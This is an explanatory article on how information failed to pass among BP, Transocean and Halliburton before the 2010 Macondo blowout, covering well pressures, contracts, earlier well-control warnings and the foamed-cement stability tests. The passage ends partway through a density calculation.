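# Information silos among BP, Transocean and Halliburton before the Macondo blowout

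## The Macondo well, the companies and how they divided the work

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo oil well, 48 miles offshore in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosions and fire killed 11 of the 126 people aboard and injured 17, and the blowout caused the largest offshore oil spill in United States history. Three companies had done most of the work on the well. BP designed it, Transocean owned and crewed the rig, and Halliburton designed and pumped the cement at the bottom.

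President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find the causes of the blowout. Its *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) concluded that the cement had failed to seal off the oil and gas, that people on the rig had misread the signs, and that all three companies had failed to get key information to those who could have used it. The report listed the "siloing" of information among the management failures. An information silo is a group that holds information others need and does not pass it on in a form they can use. Some of the silos at Macondo were inside BP and others were between the companies.

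### How mud, casing and cement hold back a well

BP was drilling for oil and gas in layers of sand 13,000 to 15,000 feet beneath the seafloor, under 4,992 feet of water. The weight of everything above puts the fluid in the sand's pores under pressure, which drillers call pore pressure. In deepwater reservoirs in the Gulf, it often exceeds 10,000 pounds per square inch (psi), which can be enough to push oil to the surface without a pump.

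While a rig is drilling, the main thing that holds this pressure back is drilling mud, a dense blend of oil or water with various additives. The crew pumps mud down the drill pipe. It flows out through the drill bit and returns to the rig through the annulus, the ring-shaped gap between the pipe and the wall of the well. The pressure at the foot of a column of fluid depends on how dense the fluid is and how tall the column:

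psi = 0.052 × density (pounds per gallon) × depth (feet)

The depth here is vertical depth, and the constant only converts units. A column one inch square and one foot tall holds 12 cubic inches and a US gallon is 231 cubic inches, so the constant is 12 divided by 231, or about 0.052.

BP's engineers wanted the crew to replace mud of about 14.0 pounds per gallon with seawater of about 8.6 pounds per gallon on 20 April, down to a depth of 8,367 feet. Drillers call replacing one fluid with another a displacement. Mud in that stretch exerts a pressure of 0.052 × 14.0 × 8,367, or about 6,090 psi, while seawater exerts about 3,740 psi. The displacement would therefore reduce the pressure on everything beneath it by about 2,350 psi, the figure BP's engineers gave in the note they sent to the rig that morning.

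If the mud is too heavy, its pressure exceeds the fracture pressure, above which the rock cracks and mud drains away into it. The mud's pressure therefore has to stay between the pore pressure and the fracture pressure, both of which change with depth. Eventually, mud heavy enough to hold back the fluids at the bottom would also crack weaker rock higher up. Before that happens, the crew stops drilling and lines the hole with casing, steel pipe in 20- to 40-foot lengths screwed end to end. It then drills on with a smaller bit, so each new string of casing is narrower than the one before.

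Cement fixes the casing in place. The cementing crew pumps it down the inside of the casing, out at the bottom and back up into the annulus, where it takes many hours to set. In the last string, the production casing, the cement at the bottom must also keep oil and gas from flowing out of the rock into the well. Because nobody can see the cement, people on the rig use pressures and volumes to judge whether it has sealed. They can also use a cement evaluation log, a survey with instruments lowered into the well, if the operator orders one.

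The blowout preventer sits on top of the wellhead on the seafloor. It is a stack of valves that at Macondo was more than five storeys tall. Some of the valves close around the drill pipe, and one, the blind shear ram, cuts through the pipe and seals the well. The riser, a wide steel pipe, carries the returning mud from the top of the blowout preventer up to the rig.

A kick is an unwanted flow of oil, gas or water into the well, and an uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. Signs of a kick include more fluid coming out of the well than going in, a rising level in the mud tanks, gas in the mud, and unexplained changes in drill pipe pressure. The crew usually responds by closing the blowout preventer around the drill pipe and pumping in heavier mud. They need to act quickly because gas expands as it rises. Ten barrels of gas at a depth of 5,000 feet can become more than 1,000 at the surface,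 and a ram in the preventer takes between 40 seconds and a minute to close. Once gas has passed the preventer and entered the riser, closing the preventer cannot stop it from reaching the rig.

In the oil industry, a barrier is anything that keeps oil and gas out of the well or off the rig, such as heavy mud, cement or a closed valve. On 20 April the crew was preparing for temporary abandonment, which means securing a finished well so that the rig can leave and another can come later to start production. The displacement to seawater, part of that job, would leave the well underbalanced, meaning that the fluid inside would press less on the rock than the oil and gas pressed inward. Safety would then depend on the cement at the bottom and on people noticing a kick soon enough to close the blowout preventer. Halliburton knew most about the cement, while the people watching for kicks worked for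 Transocean and for a Halliburton subsidiary in a different line of business.

### Who did what

BP was the operator, the company that holds the lease, designs the well and directs the work. It shared the costs and expected profits with two partners, Anadarko, which owned 25 percent of the well, and MOEX, which owned 10 percent. BP's engineers in Houston designed the well and specified how to drill it, and contractors did the physical work. On the day of the blowout, only seven of the 126 people aboard the rig were BP employees.

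Transocean, the drilling contractor, had 79 people on the rig. They ran the drilling machinery, watched the well and controlled the blowout preventer. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement for every casing string. Its subsidiary Sperry Drilling collected data from sensors on the rig and supplied two mudloggers, specialists who watch those data for signs of a kick. M-I SWACO, a subsidiary of the oilfield company Schlumberger, provided the mud and five engineers to run the mud system. Its drilling fluids specialist gave the crew the written procedure for the displacement on 20 April.

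Ten people recur in the story.

| Name | Employer | Job in April 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Morel | BP | Drilling engineer in Houston; drafted the plans for the cement job and the temporary abandonment |
| Mark Hafle | BP | Senior drilling engineer in Houston |
| Gregg Walz | BP | Engineering team leader in Houston; supervisor of Morel and Hafle |
| John Guide | BP | Wells team leader in Houston; responsible for operations on the rig |
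| Bob Kaluza | BP | Well site leader on the rig, as a temporary replacement |
| Donald Vidrine | BP | Well site leader on the rig |
| Jesse Gagliano | Halliburton | Lead cementing specialist for Macondo, with an office in BP's building |
| Jason Anderson | Transocean | Toolpusher on the rig; died in the blowout |
| Dewey Revette | Transocean | Driller on the rig; died in the blowout |
| Joseph Keith | Halliburton (Sperry Drilling) | Mudlogger on the rig |

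The well site leader, or company man, is the operator's senior representative on a rig. BP kept two aboard, who worked alternating 12-hour shifts and reported to Guide. Kaluza, one of the two at the time of the blowout, was new to the Deepwater Horizon. He was standing in for Ronnie Sepulvado, who had worked on the rig since 2001 and had gone ashore for a training course. On the contractor's side, a toolpusher supervises the drilling and the driller works the controls.

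Oil companies did not always split the work among so many firms. They merged in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and some gave up in-house research and expertise, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). Companies that used to design a whole well and supervise the job came to rely on service firms and consultants. The study's committee still placed overall decision-making with the operator, which wrote the well plan. It also observed that both operators' and contractors' staff tended to have uneven knowledge of the whole operation.

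In the Journal of Petroleum Technology article *Macondo Contractor/Operator Gaps Identified by CSB*, U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigator Mary Beth Mulcahy compared the arrangement with that at a refinery. A refinery's owner usually supplies the equipment and often the workers, so it carries the risks of both bad design and bad operation. Offshore, the operator designs the well, while the drilling contractor owns the rig, runs it from day to day and employs most of the people on it.

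BP left Transocean out of the discussions that produced the plan for temporary abandonment, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). After the accident, BP described the plan as "broad, operational guidelines" and said it had expected the crew to fill in the method from their regular practice. Transocean held that BP was responsible for detailed plans. Each company seems to have relied on the other for the detail.

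At the beginning of April 2010, BP also split its Gulf of Mexico drilling unit into separate engineering and operations branches. Until then, the engineers and operations staff on a given well had all reported to the same manager. Walz, who had taken over the engineering team only in March, now reported to an engineering manager. Guide now reported to David Sims, who had previously been his equal. The lowest-ranking manager in charge of both branches was Pat O'Bryan, the vice president for drilling and completions in the Gulf.

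On 17 April Guide wrote to Sims about the separation that "I do not know what I can and can't do." Sims replied that he did not think anything had changed. The National Commission's investigators declined to say whether the new structure was better or worse, but they found that BP's handling of authority had confused the team. Hafle later told BP's investigators that he had no idea who was accountable for compliance with the company's drilling safety standards. The change matters for the flow of information because it put Morel and Hafle, who wrote the plans, in one chain of command and the well site leaders, who had to carry them out, in the other.

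### Day rates and indemnities

BP hired the Deepwater Horizon by the day, at a rate of $533,495 in April 2010. Fuel, supplies and services brought BP's total cost to about $1 million a day. Transocean lost income when certain equipment repairs took more than 24 hours in a month. Otherwise BP kept paying, so it bore almost all the cost of pausing to think or repeating a test, and a contractor who raised a doubt was in effect asking BP to spend money.

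The contracts also set out who would pay for an accident. Offshore companies often do this with mutual indemnities, under which each side promises to cover certain losses whichever of them caused the damage. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012) on Transocean's indemnity quotes the terms of the 1998 drilling contract. Transocean took responsibility for pollution that began on or above the surface of the water, from fuel, lubricants and anything else in its control. BP took responsibility for all other pollution, including oil from the well, even where Transocean had been negligent. A general clause extended this promise to gross negligence. If Transocean's negligence ruined the hole, BP's only remedy was to require Transocean to drill it again at 80 percent of the normal rate.

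BP's April 2009 contract with Halliburton followed the same pattern. BP covered pollution from the reservoir and the cost of a blowout. Halliburton covered its own employees and equipment, and pollution from its equipment above the surface.

The Journal of Petroleum Technology puts the spill at about 4 million barrels, so a great deal of money depended on these indemnity clauses. In January 2012 the court enforced them, ruling that BP had to cover third parties' compensation claims over oil from the well even if Transocean had been grossly negligent, but did not have to cover punitive damages (Holland & Knight, 2012). Five days later, the judge applied the same reasoning to Halliburton's cement contract (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *Order and Reasons*, 2012). He added that Halliburton could not pass civil penalties under the Clean Water Act on to BP either.

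Such indemnity terms might discourage a contractor from speaking up. A cementing company that presses its doubts about a job delays a customer who is paying $1 million a day, and it may lose the next contract. If it keeps quiet, the job will probably go well, and if it goes badly, someone else pays the largest bill. The commercial pressure to keep quiet would exist without the indemnity, but the indemnity removes much of the contractor's reason to resist it.

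There are good reasons to doubt that the indemnities explain much of what happened at Macondo. The people best placed to stop the work on the rig were risking their own lives, regardless of who would pay for an oil spill. Nine of the 11 dead worked for Transocean and two for M-I SWACO. The indemnities should also have encouraged candour, because a contractor could lose its cover by deliberately hiding a known danger but not by disclosing it. BP argued that Halliburton had forfeited its indemnity by fraudulently concealing facts about its cement tests, which Halliburton denied. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agreed that fraud could void an indemnity but did not yet decide whether Halliburton had committed any. Because the indemnities left BP with most of the bill, BP had the strongest reason to ask about dangers, and it had the authority to demand answers from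 everybody.

The indemnities seem a poor explanation for why anyone on the rig floor stayed silent. They could more plausibly have affected what a company spent beforehand, for instance on a second review of a laboratory result or on sending a warning from one rig to the rest of the fleet, though this is an inference from incentives. The National Commission's investigators attributed the contractors' reticence to deference towards BP, which reflects habit and commercial standing as much as legal protection.

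### Stop-work authority and the bridging document

Offshore companies also rely on stop-work or stop-job authority, which lets any worker, whatever their rank or employer, halt a job that looks unsafe. This authority does not require anyone to tell colleagues what they need to know, and a driller who has never heard of a doubtful cement test has no reason to stop work over it. The National Commission's investigators also wrote that making everybody accountable can work well for personal safety but can leave nobody in particular responsible for the hazards that destroy a rig.

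The distinction between personal safety (falls, dropped loads and injured hands) and process safety (blowouts, fires and explosions) appears throughout the paperwork BP and Transocean shared. Each company had its own safety management system, and a Transocean safety manager testified that a vessel could not operate under both. The companies therefore agreed that Transocean's system would govern drilling on the Deepwater Horizon, with additions from BP in a bridging document, an agreement on how the operator's and contractor's safety rules fit together on a rig.

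The document was five pages long and dated from September 2008, and senior managers of both companies had signed it. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the table at its heart dealt with six topics:

- fall protection
- personal protective equipment
- travel
- general safe work practices
- incident reporting
- dive operations

Five of the six were about personal safety. Incident reporting could have carried news of a kick from one company to the other, but the Board noted that a report's value depended on what the recipient did with it. BP's additional requirements were similar. One required a formal review before anyone worked more than 28 days in a row within a 42-day period. Another had Transocean lead the investigation of serious incidents, with BP's support, and find root causes within 30 days. Under the document, a joint steering team would also meet every quarter to close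 gaps between the two systems, but the document set no date for forming the team and no goals for the safety of well operations. The revision log listed four updates, on subjects such as scaffolding, hazardous materials and a change of document custodian.

The Board found nothing in the bridging document about preventing a major accident. Transocean required a written, task-specific procedure for 106 key operations, including temporary abandonment and negative pressure tests, which check a well for leaks by lowering the pressure inside it. The bridging document did not mention these procedures or the Standing Instructions to the Driller, a written briefing on the hazards of the next 12 hours. Transocean's policy told its managers to prepare these instructions with the customer, but the Board found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon used them as the policy intended. Halliburton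 was not a party to the bridging document. Halliburton and Transocean each had a contract with BP, so the formal route for a cementing concern to reach the drill floor ran through BP.

In May 2008, BP's Gulf of Mexico drilling managers looked at a proposal to meet with contractors, go through the barriers on a well and write down which company would be responsible for each one. The proposal included a chart for dividing up the tasks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found little evidence that BP took the proposal any further with its contractors, and no record that either company divided up the barriers this way at Macondo.

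BP's internal rules also required managers to write the company's newer safety system into contracts with firms like Transocean. When the two companies amended the safety terms of the drilling contract in September 2009, they put in an older BP programme instead. The amendment included some minimum conditions on process safety, such as a formal assessment of major accident hazards, but these would take effect only when the contract came up for renewal on 18 September 2010, five months after the blowout.

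In February 2010 BP had a team assess how well the bridging documents on its contractors' rigs were working. The team reported that most of the documents were out of date or poorly understood, and that many of the contractors' supervisors had a weak grasp of their own companies' safety systems.

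## Earlier well-control warnings and who received them

Transocean had a close precedent for the Macondo blowout on file by February 2010. In December 2009, one of its North Sea rigs had lost control of a well while the crew was replacing mud with seawater, relying on a barrier that had just passed a test. Investigators found no sign that news of this incident reached the Deepwater Horizon. Another warning came on 8 March 2010, when that rig's crew took about half an hour to notice a kick at Macondo. BP never formally investigated why they were so slow to see it.

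### The Sedco 711 near miss

On 23 December 2009 the Transocean rig Sedco 711 was working for Shell in the Bardolino field in the central North Sea. The crew had finished drilling and was completing the well, which means preparing it to produce. A formation isolation valve, a mechanical valve deep in the well, held back the reservoir. According to *Sedco 711*, an article in the trade magazine Offshore Engineer, the crew first tested the valve by applying pressure from above, then did an inflow test, also called a negative pressure test. The valve held both times.

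The crew then began displacing the mud with seawater. As they did so, the well became underbalanced, the valve failed, and oil and gas started to enter the well. Feilden (2010) wrote in *A near miss for the North Sea oil industry*, a BBC report based on a leaked safety review, that earlier operations had dislodged or damaged the valve.

A rising mud level in the active pits, the tanks that the pumps draw from, reveals a kick only if the returning mud flows back into them. On Sedco 711 the crew had routed the returning mud to reserve pits, so they could not use the active pits to check for a gain. The mudlogger, who worked for Schlumberger, still noticed and reported an increase in fluid. The driller attributed it to something other than a leak. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the flow kept rising, and the mudlogger did not raise it again with the driller, the toolpusher or Shell's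 supervisor.

By the time the crew understood what was happening, gas had passed the blowout preventer and entered the riser. Fox News, citing Transocean documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal, reported that workers heard a loud noise and saw dark liquid shooting out of the well. Some ran to the lifeboats and prepared to evacuate. The crew stopped the pumps and closed two sets of valves in the blowout preventer, which brought the well under control. The gas did not ignite and nobody was hurt. Feilden added that the rig did not have enough heavy mud to pump back into the well, so the blowout preventer was the only barrier left against a major spill.

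Nearly a metric ton of oil-based mud went into the sea. According to the National Commission's investigators, the incident required 11.2 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board puts the cost at about 5.2 million euros.

In a report dated 26 January 2010, about a month after the incident, Shell's investigators found that people on the rig and ashore had believed a barrier could not fail once it had passed an inflow test. This belief led to what the investigators called a "blinkered approach", in which the crew looked for causes on the rig rather than in the well, despite clear signs of trouble. In its own review, Transocean also criticised the planning, because the well plan had not stated that the well would become underbalanced and the crew had no charts of the pressures to expect at each stage.

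Shell proposed changes for all three companies, including written instructions for well-control operations, better use of the driller's daily instructions, and a review of its bridging document with Transocean to settle which decisions needed support from shore. Shell also wanted Schlumberger to include the relevant parties in hazard assessments. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Shell and Transocean did little about the failed exchange between the mudlogger and the driller, and mainly reminded crews to watch for kicks. The Board thought the operator was best placed to fix that problem because it hires the mudlogger.

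### How far the lesson travelled inside Transocean

Transocean prepared a presentation on the incident for a conference call in March 2010. In the slides, the company warned that "tested barriers can fail" and that its well control manual did not adequately cover displacements in underbalanced wells. The presentation ended with the questions "Are we ready?" and "What if?" and a reminder to stay especially alert when a single barrier was holding back an underbalanced well. All of this applied to the work the Deepwater Horizon's crew would do a few weeks later. The National Commission's investigators found that only toolpushers working in the North Sea took part in the call.

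At the end of March, Transocean's managers were still discussing whether to tell anyone else. The company's well operations manager in the Gulf of Mexico wrote to colleagues in the North Sea that he was "still on the fence" about issuing an advisory. They replied that Shell expected an update to the well control manual, and that if only the North Sea rigs got an advisory, Shell would ask what its Transocean rigs elsewhere were doing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes the exchange, which suggests that the wider advisory owed a good deal to pressure from Shell, and BP could not apply similar pressure because it did not know about the incident.

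Transocean issued the advisory on 5 April. It consisted largely of planned changes to the wording of the company's Well Control Handbook. Before displacing a well to a lighter fluid, drill crews were to identify:

- the volumes they would pump
- the planned pumping rates
- the position of the boundaries between fluids at all times
- the pressures that would result from having fluids of different weights inside and outside the pipe
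- the point at which the well would become underbalanced

Transocean wrote that the last of these was the most important. The text ended with the warning, "Do not be complacent because the reservoir has been isolated and inflow tested."

The advice was good, but Transocean presented it in a way that made it easy to overlook. It changed only the handbook's section on completions, although a crew temporarily abandoning a well faces the same danger. It described the Sedco 711 incident only as a "well control event" caused by the failure of a tested mechanical barrier, leaving out the lost days, the cost and the mistakes.

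Transocean emailed the advisory to its general manager for North America, whose job included forwarding such material to the rigs in the Gulf. He was on vacation and later testified that he never saw it. A colleague was covering for him, but a check of both men's email accounts showed that neither had forwarded it. The company also posted the advisory on an electronic document system that the Deepwater Horizon's crew could access. The system sent notices of new documents only to employees who had subscribed to them.

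The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said the lapse occurred partly because no one was responsible for checking that the advisory had been received. It also warned against sending everyone everything, because people who receive too much information overlook urgent items. Someone therefore has to decide which lessons a crew needs before its next job and which can wait for a periodic review.

Transocean issued a fuller advisory on 14 April, six days before the blowout. It explained that because the barrier had passed its test, the Sedco 711 crew had not considered losing control of the well a realistic possibility, and that their displacement setup had prevented them from using the pits to detect a kick. Transocean repeated that "tested barriers can fail" and told rig managers to maintain normal well-control practices for the whole life of a well. They were also to make sure the driller's written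 instructions noted when a single barrier was holding back an underbalanced well.

Transocean sent the 14 April advisory only to its North Sea staff, under a title about loss of control during "upper completion". Its operations manager for the Gulf conceded that people who were drilling might not have read an advisory with that title. Sending it to the Deepwater Horizon might not have been enough, because there is no sign that the crew was using the driller's instructions properly.

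Accounts differ on who received these messages. Fox News reported that the 5 April memo had warned the Deepwater Horizon's crew, and that Transocean executives had held conference calls with managers across a fleet of nearly 150 rigs. Transocean told a committee of the British Parliament in December 2010 that it had issued the 5 April advisory to all its installations. That may be true in that every installation could find it on the document system.

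The National Commission's investigators found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon, or connected with it, saw either advisory before the blowout. The Commission also recorded, in a passage that Offshore Engineer quotes, that Transocean itself said neither the slides nor an advisory had reached the crew. These findings and the check of the two email accounts are much better evidence than a press summary of the memo's contents. They cannot completely rule out that someone came across the 5 April text on the system, because the toolpusher and driller on duty that evening died in the blowout.

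### Whether the North Sea lesson applied to the Gulf

Transocean argued that the Sedco 711 incident was not relevant to Macondo because it happened in a different sea, during completion rather than temporary abandonment, and the barrier that failed was a valve rather than cement. The company also argued that its crews did not need the advisory because it only restated good practice they already knew.

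The National Commission's investigators called the differences between the two incidents cosmetic. In both, the crew believed a test had shown that the well was secure, then displaced mud with seawater until the well was underbalanced. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had misread its test. Both crews also set up the displacement so that the pits were harder to monitor, and both explained away signs of a kick. The investigators suggested that the lesson might matter even more in deep water.

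The investigators answered the argument about good practice with evidence from Transocean's own people. They found no sign that the crew had followed any of the five steps in the 5 April advisory on the night of the blowout. Paul Johnson, Transocean's rig manager for the Deepwater Horizon, told them he had not known on 20 April that monitoring the displaced volume alone was inadequate. A Transocean executive acknowledged that reading the 14 April advisory would make anybody in the drilling industry more aware.

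Reviews of the Sedco 711 incident describe people who stopped looking for a kick because a test had gone well. This weakens Transocean's argument, since the crew was not unusually ignorant and restating the rules of kick detection does little to prevent that mistake. The useful news for another crew was that a barrier had passed its test and then failed, and that experienced people had missed the signs. No handbook could have told them that before December 2009. Hearing it might or might not have changed events at Macondo.

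Transocean was well placed to notice such patterns because it worked for so many operators. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a company report of 121 well-control events, including 71 kicks, on Transocean rigs working for 32 operators in 2009. Transocean worried most about "riser unloading", in which fluids from the riser burst out onto the rig, as they had on Sedco 711. It had also happened in February 2009 on the M.G. Hulme, Jr., a Transocean rig drilling for the Italian company Eni off West Africa. That crew, too, failed to notice a kick until gas had passed the blowout preventer. Transocean's investigators found that the driller was new to his position and that the crew had not challenged Eni on the quality of its planning.

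Transocean ran its regions as largely independent businesses. They shared corporate policies, but each region's leaders decided how to apply them. The Board attributed the two very different advisories on Sedco 711 to this arrangement. A crew in the Gulf could therefore miss a lesson that Transocean had already learned in another region. At BP, the reorganisation had instead divided the people working on a single well.

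### What other companies could have known

BP did not learn about the Sedco 711 incident from Transocean and had little chance of learning about it elsewhere. Shell had reported it to the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, as the law required. The regulator wrote to Shell about the company's responsibility for well integrity and judged that Shell and Transocean had dealt with the shortcomings. According to Offshore Engineer, neither Shell nor the regulator published any details, and the incident seems to have become public only in August 2010, when American media reported it. Feilden reported that a parliamentary committee investigating the safety of British offshore drilling questioned the head of Transocean's North Sea division that September without knowing about the incident.

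Offshore Engineer's writer accused the regulator of helping to keep the matter secret and asked why it had not notified BP. But the incident caused no injuries and a small spill, and the regulator counted 85 major or significant unplanned releases of oil and gas in the North Sea in a single year. The incident may not have stood out until Macondo showed how it could have ended. Even so, Britain's reporting system had passed the news only from the operator to the regulator.

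The industry knew about the Montara blowout off northern Australia. It began on 21 August 2009, after the crew had cemented the production casing, and for ten weeks the well released between 400 and 1,500 barrels of oil and gas a day into the Timor Sea. The National Commission's investigators grouped it with Sedco 711 because people at Montara had also trusted a barrier without good reason. However, other operators could not yet have had the full explanation, because the Montara Commission of Inquiry (2010) was still questioning witnesses on 23 March, four weeks before the Macondo blowout.

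### The kick at Macondo on 8 March 2010

Macondo had one kick before the Deepwater Horizon arrived, on 26 October 2009 at 8,970 feet, which the crew of another Transocean rig, the Marianas, controlled with heavier mud. The kick on 8 March 2010, at 13,305 feet, was more serious. The usual signs of a kick appeared, along with a drop in the mud's effective density, and the crew eventually stopped the pumps, checked for flow and closed the blowout preventer.

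The federal offshore regulator's investigation report, BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), puts the delay at 30 minutes or more. A BP document quoted by the National Commission's investigators also gives half an hour, but its description is more favorable to the crew, calling it the time before the trends became "obvious enough".

When the crew closed in the well, the drill pipe was stuck. BP had to cut it, abandon the bottom of the hole along with some expensive tools, and drill a new path around the obstruction. On 21 March the well was losing mud at 13,150 feet, slightly above the depth of the kick, so the detour seems to have taken nearly two weeks. BP was spending roughly $1 million a day, so the drilling dates suggest that the time alone cost more than $10 million.

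BP also had to change the well's design after the kick, because the pressure in the rock differed from what it had expected. The engineers used a section of casing held in reserve, added another, and planned a narrower pipe for the bottom.

BP's rules required a written report on any well-control incident and an investigation of its root causes. BOEMRE found no evidence that BP did either for the slow response on 8 March. Ian Little, the wells manager, was away in early March and had delegated his duties, including responsibility for the investigation, to Guide. Guide then took leave after his father's death, and Brett Cocales, an operations engineer, took over.

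BP instead took less formal steps. Guide told the well site leaders to "up their game" and spoke to Transocean's leaders on the rig, who admitted that their people had "screwed up" by missing the kick. He also asked Transocean's and Sperry Drilling's staff to monitor the well more closely, so the contractors did hear that BP was unhappy.

BP's geological experts studied the pressures in the rock, and the resulting lessons went to BP's drilling and completions staff in the Gulf on 18 March. BP advised them to discuss any sign of a pressure change immediately, however subtle, and not to fear false alarms. It also called for better communication on the rig and with Houston, because before each kick people had either missed the early signs or not discussed them widely enough.

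This advice was sensible, and parts of it would have been very useful on the evening of 20 April. But the geologists were trying to explain how the rock behaved, not how the crew did. According to BOEMRE, a document that Morel, Hafle and Cocales presented to them on 18 March contained no measures for detecting kicks faster. BOEMRE also found no evidence that the three raised the detection problem with anyone else working on Macondo.

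BP's managers had doubts about several of the people involved. After the blowout, Guide told BP's investigators he had thought the Deepwater Horizon's team had become "too comfortable" after a run of successes. Hafle told them he had believed that Sperry Drilling was short of qualified mudloggers and that some did not understand how to monitor the well. Before the blowout, Sims wrote that the well site leaders were excellent drillers but "not well control experts". BOEMRE cites this remark under the same document number as an angry draft to Guide that Sims never sent, so Guide may never have read the remark.

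BP staff also understood the danger. On 14 March, Jimmy Adams, a BP well site leader, reminded Hafle that gas in the riser had burned down rigs and killed people.

A joint investigation could have combined these doubts with what the crew knew. The bridging document already provided for one, led by Transocean, after a serious incident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argues that operators and drilling contractors should investigate together because each understands a different part of the risk. Shell's inquiry into Sedco 711 had at least produced actions for the operator, the drilling contractor and the mudlogger's employer. At Macondo, neither the separate conversations nor the geological study explained the half-hour delay.

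Sperry Drilling sent live readings from the rig to a room in BP's Houston offices, but BP used the room mainly for meetings, and nobody there monitored the readings for signs of a kick. Transocean received no live data onshore. BP was developing a system to analyse such data and give advice in real time, with a first trial due in the last quarter of 2010. The National Commission's investigators pointed out that BP did not take the simpler step of having a person monitor the data in the meantime.

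According to BOEMRE, ten of the 11 people with well-control duties on 8 March were on duty again on 20 April, including the driller, Revette, and the mudlogger, Keith. They had been there for the March kick, and Guide had spoken to their leaders about it, so a failure to pass on information cannot explain why the kick did not make them more watchful.

Guide had wanted the extra vigilance to last until the rig disconnected from the well, but he later conceded that it had lasted only until the negative pressure test. The National Commission's investigators thought this was probably because BP had concentrated on monitoring during drilling. That emphasis had some basis, since in a 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf, most had occurred during drilling and only one while a crew was abandoning a well. The March kick also occurred during drilling. Sedco 711 had recently had a kick after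 drilling had finished and the barrier had passed its test, but Transocean had shared its full account of that kick only within the North Sea.

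## Halliburton's cement tests and what BP was told

Between February and April 2010, Halliburton's laboratory in Broussard, Louisiana, ran four stability tests on the foamed cement for the bottom of the Macondo well. Three failed, and the result of the fourth is debatable. BP received only one of the results before the cement went down the well. It showed a failure, but nobody at BP seems to have recognised this. Unlike the Sedco 711 advisories, which stayed inside Transocean, this warning reached another company, but it had no effect.

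### Why BP and Halliburton chose foamed cement

Foamed cement is cement slurry, the wet mixture that a crew pumps down a well, with fine bubbles of nitrogen in it. An ordinary slurry weighs about 15 pounds per gallon (ppg), while a foamed one can weigh as little as 5 ppg. According to the National Commission's investigators, foamed cement presses less on the surrounding rock because it is lighter, and the crew can adjust its density during the job by changing the flow of nitrogen.

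The rock at Macondo cracked so easily that heavy cement could fracture it. BP had lost thousands of barrels of mud into the last section of the hole, and it stopped drilling at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200. BOEMRE explained that the rock in that section was weakest near the bottom.

The plan to use foamed cement came before these losses. Morel seems to have suggested it first, hoping it would make the cement stronger over the life of the well, and Gagliano agreed. By February they planned to add enough nitrogen to a 16.7 ppg base slurry to bring it down to 14.5 ppg. The mud losses in early April strengthened the case for foam. In the final design, nitrogen would expand about 39 barrels of slurry to about 48, with a few barrels of unfoamed cement ahead of and behind it.

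Operators use foamed cement less often at this depth, or in wells filled with synthetic oil-based mud, as Macondo was. Shell often used it for production casing in the deepwater Gulf, but BP had little experience with this. On 8 March Erick Cunningham, BP's in-house cementing expert, warned Morel that the oil in the mud would weaken most foaming agents, and that nitrogen would break out of the cement if mud contaminated it.

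In a stable foam, the bubbles stay small, separate and evenly spread until the cement sets. If the foam is unstable, they can merge, which may leave the hardened cement porous enough for oil and gas to pass through. In severe cases, the foam's gas escapes from the slurry altogether. The investigators found that technical authorities had not settled exactly what unstable foam does in a well, but all agreed that nobody should pump it.

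Most of the dry cement ingredients were already on the rig. Halliburton had designed the blend for Kodiak #2, the BP well that the Deepwater Horizon had drilled before Macondo. *JIT Macondo Well Testing* (2011), a laboratory study by Oilfield Testing & Consulting for federal investigators, lists both a defoamer, which removes bubbles, and a foam stabiliser, which preserves them, in the recipe. If tests showed the blend was unsuitable, Halliburton could send a new one to the rig.

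### How a foam stability test works

The American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes many of the industry's technical standards, publishes a recommended procedure for testing whether foamed cement stays stable. A technician mixes the base slurry and then whips it with air in a sealed blender until the foam has the density intended for the well. The technician can then pour the foam into a graduated cylinder, leave it for two hours and look for signs of instability. Alternatively, the technician can let the foam set in a closed plastic mould, take out the solid cement and measure its density at the top, middle and bottom.

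Halliburton measured the density of set cement in all four of its tests. If the bottom of a sample is much denser than the top, the bubbles have risen or the solids have sunk. If both ends have the same density but are well above the target, either gas has escaped or the laboratory did not mix enough into the slurry.

The API lists five signs of an unstable foam:

- more than a trace of free fluid
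- large bubbles on top of the sample
- an excessive gap at the top of the specimen
- streaks, or a change from light to dark between top and bottom
- large variations in density from top to bottom

None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. Someone with experience has to decide how much fluid counts as more than a trace and how much variation counts as large, so an outsider cannot tell from a table of densities whether the cement passed.

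The API's procedure for foamed cement also does not cover conditioning, which means stirring the base slurry, often at high temperature, before foaming it. Several experts told the National Commission's investigators that a laboratory should not condition the slurry for this test, because on a rig the crew usually adds nitrogen right after mixing. Halliburton replied that it based the conditioning time on the pumping time, but the only standard it cited to support this concerned unfoamed cement.

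### The four results

The investigators pieced together the following results from Halliburton's laboratory records. Densities are in ppg.

| Date (2010) | Top | Bottom | Target | Conditioning | Verdict | Did BP have the result before the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | 14.5 | None | Unstable | No |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 2 hours (reported to BP as none) | Unstable | Yes, on 8 March and again on 1 April |
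| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | 14.5 | 1.5 hours | Unstable | No, Halliburton never sent it |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 3 hours | Arguable | No, Halliburton sent it on 26 April |

A rough calculation shows what these numbers mean. A gallon of base slurry weighs 16.7 pounds. For the foam to weigh 14.5 ppg, those 16.7 pounds have to fill 16.7 ÷ 14.5 = 1.152 gallons, so each gallon of slurry needs 0.152 gallons of gas. In general:

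gas per gallon of base slurry = (16.7 ÷ measured density) − 1

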